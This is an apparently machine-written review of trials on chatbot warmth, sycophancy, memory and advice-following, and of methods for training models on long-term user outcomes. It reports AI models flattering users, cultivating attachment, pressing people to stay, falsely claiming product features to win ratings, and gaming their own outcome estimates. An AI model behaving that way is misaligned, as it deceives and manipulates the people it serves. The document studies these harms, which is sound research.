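Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement because the researchers had written them that way. Real people might tire of a flattering assistant, or get something from it that a rating doesn't record. Several teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or an alternative, and followed them for between a few minutes and a month. So far they have found clear effects on how attached people become to an AI, but effects on well-being have mostly been small or too small to detect.

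### A month with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a trial, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, that was designed to separate enjoyment of an AI from attachment to it. Her team paid 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race.

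The chatbots' behaviour ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, which meant joking, showing emotion, claiming experiences of their own and confiding in the user. The team also randomly assigned each participant to discuss either British policy or personal matters such as health and relationships, and gave half of the participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the same models and answered more questions about a month later.

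Kirk's team used a steering vector to set how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model picks the next word. A steering vector v is another such list, added to the activations h at a chosen layer to change the model's behaviour. The model then continues with h + λv, where λ sets the strength. The team trained v on pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Adding v made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The trials used five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

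Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but a participant can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector changed more than warmth. On a test of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The results therefore reflect a mixture of friendliness, self-disclosure and flattery, and don't show which of these caused which effect.

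### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to have it again. Wanting can persist without liking, as Berridge argued about addiction. Kirk's team measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate how likeable and how engaging the model was, from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, people reported how strongly they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

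After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to a colder manner. People found the two kinds of model almost equally helpful. A developer who relied on ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much users will enjoy a relationship-seeking model a month later.

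Attachment did not fade in the same way. Separation distress was 6.04 points higher with warm, relationship-seeking models than with cold ones, and people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.83 points higher. Separation distress also rose over the month in every group, by 1.92 points a week on average and slightly faster with the warm models. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model for good, so it may partly reflect the coming loss rather than a steadily growing bond. That loss less easily explains the 6-point difference between warm and cold models, because both groups were losing their model.

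Kirk's team argue that this case differs from a long friendship, where excitement also wears off while attachment deepens and nobody worries about it. Their reason is that people's sense that the AI understood them fell over the month, and fell faster with the warm models. That sense of being understood still ended higher with warm models than with cold ones, and averaged more than 10 points higher over the month.

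The study also included a measure that didn't rely on self-report. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between leaving immediately and spending extra unpaid time on a goodbye. Forty-four percent stayed to say goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). But people said goodbye to warm and cold models at similar rates on average, because a surprising number said goodbye to the coldest model. About 16% of those people felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

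On most measures of liking and attachment, the effect peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. The team scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour and found that it increased between 2023 and 2025. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral. Later models may differ.

### One more case in 23

Average liking could fall while average wanting rose even if no single person showed both changes. Kirk's team therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting, then grouped participants by the directions of the two trends.

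| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The team regard wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern seen in 23.0% of people, as a signal that a dependency is forming. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking (warm) model instead of a relationship-avoiding (cold) one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Their reported odds ratio implies that roughly 25% of people showed the pattern with warm models and 21% with cold ones, so most people who showed it with a warm model would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The estimate rose to one additional case for every 11 people when the team compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

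The sorting is coarse because it uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking slipped by a fraction of a point counts the same as one who came to find the conversations tedious. The wanting trend is also based on only four weekly answers to a single question. The p-value of 0.025 for the 1-in-23 figure comes from a test for an increase only. It would be about 0.05 in a test for a change in either direction. The trial's schedule also fixed how often people talked to the AI, so the trial could not show whether people in this group would have neglected anything to talk to it more.

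### Health after four weeks

Before and after the month, participants filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, which the team combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The narrow intervals make a large average effect in either direction unlikely. Warm models improved mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit wore off over the sessions.

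People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (−0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether talking about personal troubles every day had done harm or debating policy had done good, the team compared both groups with people who had only one session. After a month, those who had discussed politics were in better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had discussed personal matters were about the same. The team suggest that the personal conversations may have done no direct harm but taken up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

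That explanation depends on the weakest comparison in the paper, between people who had one session and people who had a month of them. The team randomly assigned people to models, topics and memory within each trial, but did not randomly assign them to a trial. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, and the analysis adjusts for their health at the start. But people willing to do twenty sessions may differ from people who sign up for one, and the longer trial also brought regular payment and a daily routine.

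The figure for the political group also appears to contain a misprint. The paper reports a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.25. An interval from an ordinary regression is centred on the estimate, but the midpoint of this one is 0.165. If 0.09 is correct and the precision was similar to that for the personal group (an estimate of 0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07), the political interval should run from about 0.035 to 0.145. If the printed interval is correct instead, the benefit could be about 0.165, nearly twice as large. The benefit is above zero in both cases.

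### What memory changes

Memory affected people less than its effect on sycophancy in models might suggest. Participants in Kirk's trial did notice it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose AI did gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose AI didn't. Yet memory did not detectably change how much they liked the model or how healthy they were at the end. It made them see the AI as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 3 points, and made AI systems in general seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warm model thought it remembered more, by 13 points.

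In September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial whose main subject was personalisation. Participants' closeness to the AI grew over the five days whether or not the system was personalised, but what they revealed differed somewhat. The number of opinions, experiences, feelings and facts they disclosed in their messages rose by about 0.16 per session with the unpersonalised model and by about 0.25 with the model that remembered. They didn't report disclosing any more to the model that remembered, so they may have been adding to their profiles faster without noticing. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

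On the first day, people with personalised models were less inclined to take the AI's advice than people with the ordinary one, by more than a third of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that a system can feel intrusive if it seems to know things about you too soon. But the memory-based model had no memories to draw on yet, so the result for that group is probably explained by its instructions to personalise, which were its only difference from the ordinary model that day.

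The trial also measured how comfortable people felt asking other people for advice. Over the five days, comfort fell among those using the ordinary model or the memory-based one, but not among those whose model drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The difference between the questionnaire group and the ordinary-model group was clear for asking experts and borderline for asking friends. Akbulut and colleagues think a model that recalls yesterday's conversation resembles a human confidant and can more easily replace one, whereas a model that uses survey answers is obviously a machine. This explanation is plausible, but the trial had no group without AI, so some of the fall could come from answering the same questions twice.

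Both trials used memory under favourable conditions. After their model escalated the emotional content of conversations in a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues rewrote its instructions to prevent this. Neither team trained a model on its users' reactions, the method by which the model in the simulations learned to target people. A few weeks of assigned topics also give an assistant much less information for building a profile than a user's whole chat history would.

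### Three weeks of agreement

The steering vector made a model both warmer and more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) kept the tone the same and varied only how the model responded to people's views. The study assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic model that supported whatever the person thought, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI at all. All three versions used GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier sessions. For the neutral version, the researchers had to run each reply through the model again to remove the validation it added by default.

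People in the AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. An AI's agreement is most likely to be harmful in such cases, so the effects of sycophancy are probably smaller in everyday use than in the trial.

By the end, people with the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Cohen's d (the gap between averages divided by the spread among people) was 0.20, which means a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, so people's opinion of their social lives seems to have changed more than their social lives did.

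The sycophantic group also came closer to treating AI as an equal source of personal advice. People in all groups still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral model (d = 0.19). The team trace the fall in social satisfaction to how well people felt understood by the AI compared with the humans in their lives. They felt better understood by the humans by 0.56 points with the neutral model, but by only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. After accounting for this difference in feeling understood, the remaining effect on social satisfaction was no longer statistically significant. The analysis can't prove which came first, because people who were already dissatisfied with their friends might also have rated the AI as more understanding.

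It isn't clear that anyone's satisfaction fell below what it would have been without AI. The reported comparison is with the neutral model, and the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't serve as a baseline for the weekly ones. People felt better after conversations with the sycophantic model than after those with the other two, but the three AI groups did not differ in emotional well-being.

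Shorter experiments by the same team suggest how the effect might begin. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem once with either the sycophantic or the neutral model. Those who used the sycophantic model expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough (d = 0.26), and someone who feels that way is probably less likely to call a friend about it. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen style gave the most useful advice.

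Myra Cheng led the study *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it found that a single conversation with sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict. Denton and colleagues report that the conversation also made people less willing to repair the relationship. But in a further experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues ran with 1,099 people, the sycophantic model did not lead participants to blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side.

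The results may differ because sycophancy was compared with different alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral model to separate the effect of hearing agreement from the effect of not being challenged. If being questioned makes people more willing to admit fault, sycophancy will look harmful compared with a model that questions them, but harmless compared with a neutral one. An assistant that never asks the woman what she is avoiding would then be about as bad for her as one that tells her she is right.

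### Advice that people follow

A warm model might also matter because people follow its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of GPT-4o as an adviser with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who talked to the model for 20 minutes about their health, career or a relationship, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers contacted people again after two weeks, and 60% reported following the advice even when it concerned severe problems and the stakes were high.

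Their well-being did not improve as a result. According to a machine-written summary of *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, the comparison group had casual conversations, so any benefit of company or attention would have been present in both groups. Two weeks is also a short time for career advice to improve someone's life. Someone who followed the AI's advice to have an overdue talk with a partner could well feel worse at that point and better a few months later.

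The 75% may also include people who truthfully reported following the advice but would have done the same thing without it. People often ask for advice on something they already intend to do, and a model that tends to agree will often recommend it. But even if only half of the 75% acted because of what the model said, that would be a lot of influence for one short conversation, and bad advice could influence people in the same way as good advice.

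### Heavy users

In a four-week trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four, even though both the participants and the chatbot behaved differently across conditions.

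People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Because the amount of use was not randomly assigned, this result, which critics of AI companions often cite, doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, a participant whose boyfriend left her in the second week would probably have chatted more and been lonelier at the end of the month. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not correct for this, because the break-up came later. Trust in the chatbot and attraction to it were also associated with greater dependence and more problematic use, but these associations may not be causal either.

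Heavy use could instead make some people lonelier, leading them to use the chatbot more, and this loop would produce the same figures. Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but these leave the direction of causation equally uncertain. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, for instance by capping messages for some of them.

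### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can improve people's mental health comes from one built for therapy. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a trial of the Therabot chatbot by Michael Heinz and others at Dartmouth College. Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than a place on a waiting list did. A waiting list is easy to outperform because people on one get neither attention nor any reason to expect improvement, but it is a realistic comparison for the many people who would otherwise get no treatment. Heinz and his co-authors say companion chatbots can be highly engaging, but nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat symptoms at this level.

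General-purpose chatbots seem able to lift people's mood for a while. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared three five-minute conversations on emotional topics with writing about the same topics in a journal. People reported greater happiness after the conversations. Both groups began by writing a response, but only one received replies, so the benefit probably came from the exchange and not just from putting feelings into words.

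The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Julian De Freitas led a 2024 paper titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, but his experiments on farewells also showed companions pressing people to stay. A review by Denton and colleagues concludes that companions can reduce chronic loneliness and improve several aspects of long-term well-being in people who already have a moderate social network, but it also cites research linking sustained use to withdrawal and loneliness. If both are right, companions help people who have friends more than people who don't. This is a problem because the most attached users are often lonely to begin with.

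### Why the results differ

| Trial | Time with the AI | People | What differed between groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk's team | Weekdays for 4 weeks | 2,028 UK adults | Warmth, topic, memory | Warmth raised attachment; no detectable effect of warmth on health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 people | Voice or text, type of conversation | No significant effects |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | 1,364 US adults | Agreement, neutrality, challenge, no AI | Agreement went with lower social satisfaction |
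| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 992 people | Type of personalisation | Closeness grew in all groups |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | 2,302 UK adults | Advice or a comparison conversation | Most followed the advice; no gain in well-being |

Some of the disagreement comes from how long the studies ran. Heffner and colleagues measured happiness right after short conversations and found a benefit. Kirk's team also found that warm models lifted people's mood after a conversation, but over their longer trial the lift shrank and health scores did not change. Even a month is short compared with the time people may spend with an assistant. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A loss of skill at handling difficult conversations might take as long to appear.

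The comparison group probably explains more. Therabot was compared with a waiting list and Heffner's chatbot with a journal, while most of the trials in the table compared one chatbot with another. If a warm and a cold model both made people slightly less lonely by the same amount, a trial comparing them would find no effect. So the null result on health in Kirk's trial applies to warmth, and doesn't rule out an effect from talking to an AI every day.

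The populations also differ. Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve, whereas a census-matched sample includes many people who are doing well and have little room to improve. This would make benefits harder to detect in a general sample, though people who are doing well could still get much worse.

Some results appear to conflict because the studies measured different things. In Ibrahim's trial, sycophancy lowered satisfaction with social interactions but did not change social contact. In Kirk's trial, relationship-seeking models, which were also more sycophantic, did not change social health, a score that combined loneliness with social contact. Both results can hold if people see their friends as often as before but enjoy it slightly less.

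It is harder to explain why the sense of being understood by the AI fell over four weeks in Kirk's trial but rose over three weeks in Ibrahim's, most steeply with the sycophantic model. Kirk's participants used a smaller model almost every day, and half of them debated policy with it. Ibrahim's participants had fewer and often longer conversations, always about their own lives, with a model that told some of them they were right. Kirk's team asked about the week as a whole and included a question about feeling connected, while Ibrahim's asked after each conversation. Any of these differences could matter, and finding out would require a trial that ran both models on the same schedule.

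### What an average can hide

Kirk's team estimated the effect of relationship-seeking models on emotional health at 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. If these models had made 2% of people worse off by a full standard deviation, a serious decline, and left the other 98% unaffected, the average effect would be −0.02, which is inside the interval. About 800 people in the trial talked to a relationship-seeking model, and 2% of them would be 16 people. In a service with 100 million similar users, 2% would be two million.

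This would be hard to detect from the spread of scores. A harmed minority would stretch the lower end, but in this example the standard deviation would rise by only about 1%, and with 800 people it varies by about 2.5% by chance alone. Harm and benefit can also cancel out. If warm models made one person in ten worse off by half a standard deviation and another one in ten better off by the same amount, the average effect would be zero. A trial can't directly identify who was harmed and who benefited, because nobody spends the same month both with the warm model and without it.

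Researchers can instead check whether the effect is larger in groups they think are vulnerable. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy on their main outcomes were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This counts against the view that only isolated people are at risk. But such tests need far larger samples than a test of the average effect, and they can't detect a vulnerability that nobody thought to measure, such as a recent break-up.

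The people most at risk may be missing from these studies, because someone in crisis is unlikely to sign up for twelve scheduled sessions on a survey platform, or to finish them. Almost 9% of those who started Kirk's month-long trial didn't finish, and about 16% of the people in Ibrahim's AI groups dropped out. Dropout rates did not differ between conditions, which makes it less likely that one kind of model drove people away. But both rates are several times larger than the 2% minority in the example.

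Trials of this size are too small to reliably detect rare and severe harm. Participants in Kirk's study had a button for reporting harm, and used it only for technical problems. When no cases occur among n people, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3/n, which for about 2,000 people is 1.5 in a thousand. At that rate, a service with 100 million users would harm 150,000 of them. The real rate among such users could be far lower, or it could be higher because the researchers monitored the conversations, limited their length and gave people weekly guidance, which a commercial app may not do.

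For the same reason, the trial would have missed the benefit if 2% of people, perhaps those with nobody else to talk to, had gained a full standard deviation from a warm companion.

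## Training for long-term outcomes

A month-long trial can show that people did better with one finished model than with another. To train a model on the same outcome, developers also need to know which of its replies to encourage. Suppose the woman reports after a month that she sees her situation more clearly. She has read 300 replies by then, and any of them, or none, might have helped. Tracing a late result back to earlier actions is called credit assignment.

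### From a month to a single reply

The simplest method gives all 300 replies the same credit. If the month went well, training makes each of them slightly more likely, including the useless ones. Over enough users, helpful replies should turn up more often in good months than in bad ones.

A survey large enough to help developers choose between two models may be far too small to measure the effect of one reply. Suppose each reply of a certain kind raises a user's survey score for the month by 0.001 standard deviations, and the effects add up, so that 300 of them raise it by 0.3. Researchers comparing a model that always replied this way with one that never did would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting the effect of one particular reply, such as the seventeenth, they would need about 31 million. If they knew which kind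 of reply to look for and mixed it at random with other kinds throughout each person's month, they would need about 105,000.

Anderson and colleagues expect training to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful, because feedback becomes rarer and noisier as the time horizon grows. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) at Google wanted to optimise recommendations for whether users came back, but return visits were sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation, so they used surrogates, which are earlier signals that predict the later outcome.

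Judging each reply separately can even give a higher reward to the reply that is worse for the user in the long term. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the most immediately helpful answer in tutoring is often the solution, which teaches the pupil nothing.

### Where a longer-term signal could come from

The easiest option is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking whether a reply helps the user live with ambiguity, invites them to take another person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement. "He's probably just busy" fails the first test, while "you can't know yet, and that's hard" passes it. A grader scores each reply on its own and the score becomes the reward, so training doesn't have to work out which earlier reply led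 to a later outcome. But someone has to show that replies with these features improve users' lives over the following months. Even if they do, training a model to maximise a feature can still go wrong. For instance, the model might invite the woman to see the man's side even on nights when he has treated her badly.

A more expensive option is to train a value model, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will turn out, based on past conversations with known outcomes. Developers can then reward a reply by how much it changes the prediction. If the estimated chance of a good outcome is 0.40 before a reply and 0.46 after it, the reply immediately earns a reward of 0.06, before the outcome is known. However, something that predicts a good outcome may not cause it. If users who mention their friends tend to do well, the system could raise the prediction by getting a user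 to mention her friends, whether or not she ever sees them.

Developers could also compare whole histories of conversations, preferring those that end in less regret or more clarity. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, with one score for each history instead of each reply. This method can penalise patterns that no single reply contains, such as eleven nights of the same reassurance. But each comparison yields only one judgement about hundreds of replies, and the two histories usually belong to different people, so one may end better for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

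Value models and comparisons of histories both require data on how things turned out. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting it through opt-in surveys days or weeks later, combining established questionnaires with questions about the particular decision. Developers would average the answers for each model or attach them to individual histories. They would first use the results to evaluate models, and would train on the results only after validating them.

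It isn't obvious when to send such a survey. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports that the team behind POPROX, a research platform for news recommendation, knew of little or no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to have a visible effect, or how long the effect lasts. If the woman's survey arrives the next morning, it will mostly record relief. After six months, a new job or boyfriend may affect her answers more than anything the assistant wrote.

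### Potential-based shaping

Developers can use a value model's predictions without changing which policy is best. The method, called potential-based shaping, comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and others. Developers choose a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising situation s looks. Whenever the situation changes from s to s′, they add a bonus to the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

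Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 0.4 while the woman is making no progress, 0.6 once she has worked out what to ask the man, 0.8 once she has asked him, and 0 once the month has ended and the real outcome has arrived. If she goes through every stage, the bonuses are +0.2, +0.2 and −0.8, which total −0.4. If she never leaves the first stage, the only bonus is −0.4. The intermediate terms always cancel, leaving −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. When γ is below 1, the total is the same if the bonuses are discounted along with the other rewards. Every policy therefore receives the same addition, so the best policy does not change.

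The system also can't gain extra reward by repeating the same progress. If it helps her work out her question, lets her slide back and helps her again, it gains 0.2, loses 0.2 and gains 0.2, which is the same total as helping her once. A plain bonus for every calm evening can be collected repeatedly, so it could train a system to favour outcomes in which she never rings the man.

Reward shaping helps with credit assignment because the system receives some reward for a useful reply the same night, without waiting until the end of the month. But it doesn't help specify the target, because it leaves the best policy unchanged even if that policy is bad for the user. If the final reward is the number of return visits, a well-chosen potential function helps the system learn sooner how to get them. Anderson and colleagues likewise say that someone still has to specify the long-term objective.

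The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy. Real training stops short of that, so a poor potential can still affect the model that users get. If the developers never collect the real outcome and instead reward a high prediction at the end, the guarantee no longer holds, and the prediction becomes a new proxy with the usual problems.

### Weighted sums and floors

A long-term objective usually has several components. The system can be trained to maximise a weighted sum, w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃, where each J is the average score on one component and each w is its weight. In constrained training, it maximises such a sum, or a single component, subject to a floor such as J₃ ≥ 50. A common method gives the floor its own weight, which rises while the score is below the floor and falls towards zero once the score is above it.

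Suppose researchers measure three components from 0 to 100 and get these invented results.

| | Calm | Clarity | Human contact | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Assistant that is always ready to talk | 90 | 65 | 30 | 61.7 |
| Assistant that encourages users to see friends | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60.0 |

The weighted sum selects the first assistant, although its users have half as much human contact as they would have without it. A minimum of 50 for contact rules out the first assistant, so the second is selected instead.

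Raising the weight on contact above 0.375, with the rest split equally, would also reverse the choice. But if a later version of the first assistant scored 100 on calm and clarity and still 30 on contact, the weight on contact would have to exceed 0.6. At that weight, a point of contact counts for as much as three points of calm, even among users who see their friends every day. A floor on contact can prevent the loss without distorting every other decision in this way.

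Floors also have problems. If contact appears only in the floor, training will let it fall to 50 whenever that increases calm, as it would with any attribute missing from the proxy. A group can also meet a floor on average while a minority falls far below it. A widower who started with a contact score of 20 would be below the floor whatever the assistant did. A fairer floor for him would be the contact he would have had without the assistant, which developers would have to estimate from people who didn't use it.

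### Rating advice after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to delay a language model's reward until the rater knows how its advice turned out. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the advice influences that prediction. For example, a shopper who is falsely told that a television has 8K resolution may rate the advice highly until the television arrives. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the paper's method, a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and then a person or another model rates the advice. The simulation can contain mistakes without creating an incentive for the assistant to lie, provided that the assistant's claims don't affect the simulated facts.

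The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, with a larger Llama simulating the user and rating the advice. In the shopping task, the user needed a particular feature, and only the assistant had information about which products had it. Each decision scored 0 if the user bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings continued, the ratings rose but this score fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both the ratings and the score.

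They then had 200 people shop with one of two models. Each person rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Model trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | Decision score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
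| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two models received almost the same immediate rating, so a company that tested them on satisfaction at the end of a chat would have found almost no difference between them.

These are large differences, but the task was unusually favourable to the method. The outcome was a fact about a product, and people learned it within minutes. Participants shopped for features the researchers had assigned, using a few preset questions. The method also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. It can correct the mistaken belief that a television has 8K resolution, but if the assistant has changed what someone wants, that person will judge the outcome in hindsight by the changed preferences. To use the method for the woman, a program would have to simulate how one particular man would react if she asked him where she stood. Liang and colleagues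 acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the case.

The benefit carried over somewhat to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model scored 66.7% on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 70.0% for the model trained on immediate ratings and 68.5% for the original.

A second experiment trained a model on what simulated users had learned from it. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), a small Llama model explained medical information to GPT-4o mini, which played a patient leaving hospital. GPT-4o mini took a comprehension test straight after the conversation, and the result determined the Llama model's reward. Comprehension rose during training, while the explanations became shorter and easier to read. Neither experiment trained a model on what happened to a real person weeks later.

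### Recommenders trained on surveys and return visits

Recommender systems have learned from real users for longer, though mostly about satisfaction with one item or willingness to come back. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trained the ranking on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The app showed the question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those produced a click, so the team got at most one answer per 10,000 views. Clicks and watch time would have drowned out such a rare signal, so the team gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which it used to correct the main ranking. The team reports that the system improved user satisfaction in live tests and that the company has adopted it.

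Li and colleagues checked the survey against behaviour and found that people who said they were satisfied with a video engaged with it more than they usually did, while dissatisfied people engaged less. This is some evidence that people answer sincerely. But a survey is most useful where its answers differ from behaviour, and an overall correlation doesn't show which is right in those cases. The survey also covers only the video on the screen, so it corrects watch time as a measure of present experience but doesn't measure effects that appear later, such as the following month.

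Other projects aim for longer-term outcomes, but the outcome is that people return to the product. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well videos match their interests, with the stated aim of getting them to return to the app more often. In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, ask users whether they intend to come back for similar content. They wrote in their preprint that clicks and likes fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention", but in the published abstract that these signals fail to capture whether a recommendation supports a future return to the platform.

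Pinterest had to decide which earlier action should get credit for a return visit. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), people may come back days or weeks later, and a notification or a change of plan can also prompt the visit. The team linked later visits to items that users had saved, and used this link as a surrogate reward in training. An experiment on 24 million users found better long-term retention. This shows that developers can train on a delayed outcome at very large scale when the company's servers record it automatically, which they do for return visits but not for a user's friendships.

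### Loneliness in a simulation

Simulations can avoid the measurement problem because researchers can read the simulated user's condition directly. This let Adorno and colleagues train some agents on long-term well-being and compare them with agents trained on engagement, in a simulation of loneliness where repeated comfort does harm.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the user's loneliness starts at 5 out of 10. A comforting reply lowers it by 3 for the evening but raises the next day's starting level by 0.2. A reply that encourages the user to ring a friend lowers it by only 1 that evening, but also lowers the next day's starting level by 0.2. An agent rewarded for each evening's relief will choose comfort every time. After 20 evenings, the starting level is 9 with comfort and 1 with encouragement. An agent rewarded for lowering the starting level would easily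 find the better policy in a simulation, because the simulation already specifies that level.

*Machine Love* (2023) describes an earlier simulation in which an evolutionary process redesigned a simple world to increase either engagement or flourishing. When the process selected for engagement, both rose for a while. Flourishing then fell as the process settled on a world full of attractive places that seemed to offer belonging but did little to satisfy the need for it. When the process selected for flourishing, engagement also rose, because the simulated people spent more time meeting their needs. If real life were like this, a company could train for well-being and still keep users engaged. But the simulation assumed that what attracts people can differ from what satisfies them, so it can't show how common that difference is.

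### Proposals without results from real users

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using measurements taken over long periods as constraints or rewards in training. It suggests building preference data that cover longer periods, and having systems use what users write to estimate conditions such as loss of skill. Rewarding a system based on its own estimates is risky, because it could make them more favourable without helping the user.

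*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) proposes training a system for health and behavioural support to maximise engagement and adherence to a programme within emotional and ethical limits. Long-term well-being would be part of the reward. Livella, Bolis and colleagues propose a recommender in which one module maximises engagement while another discourages excessive sessions. They study it with simulated users who have two decision systems, like those of Kleinberg and colleagues.

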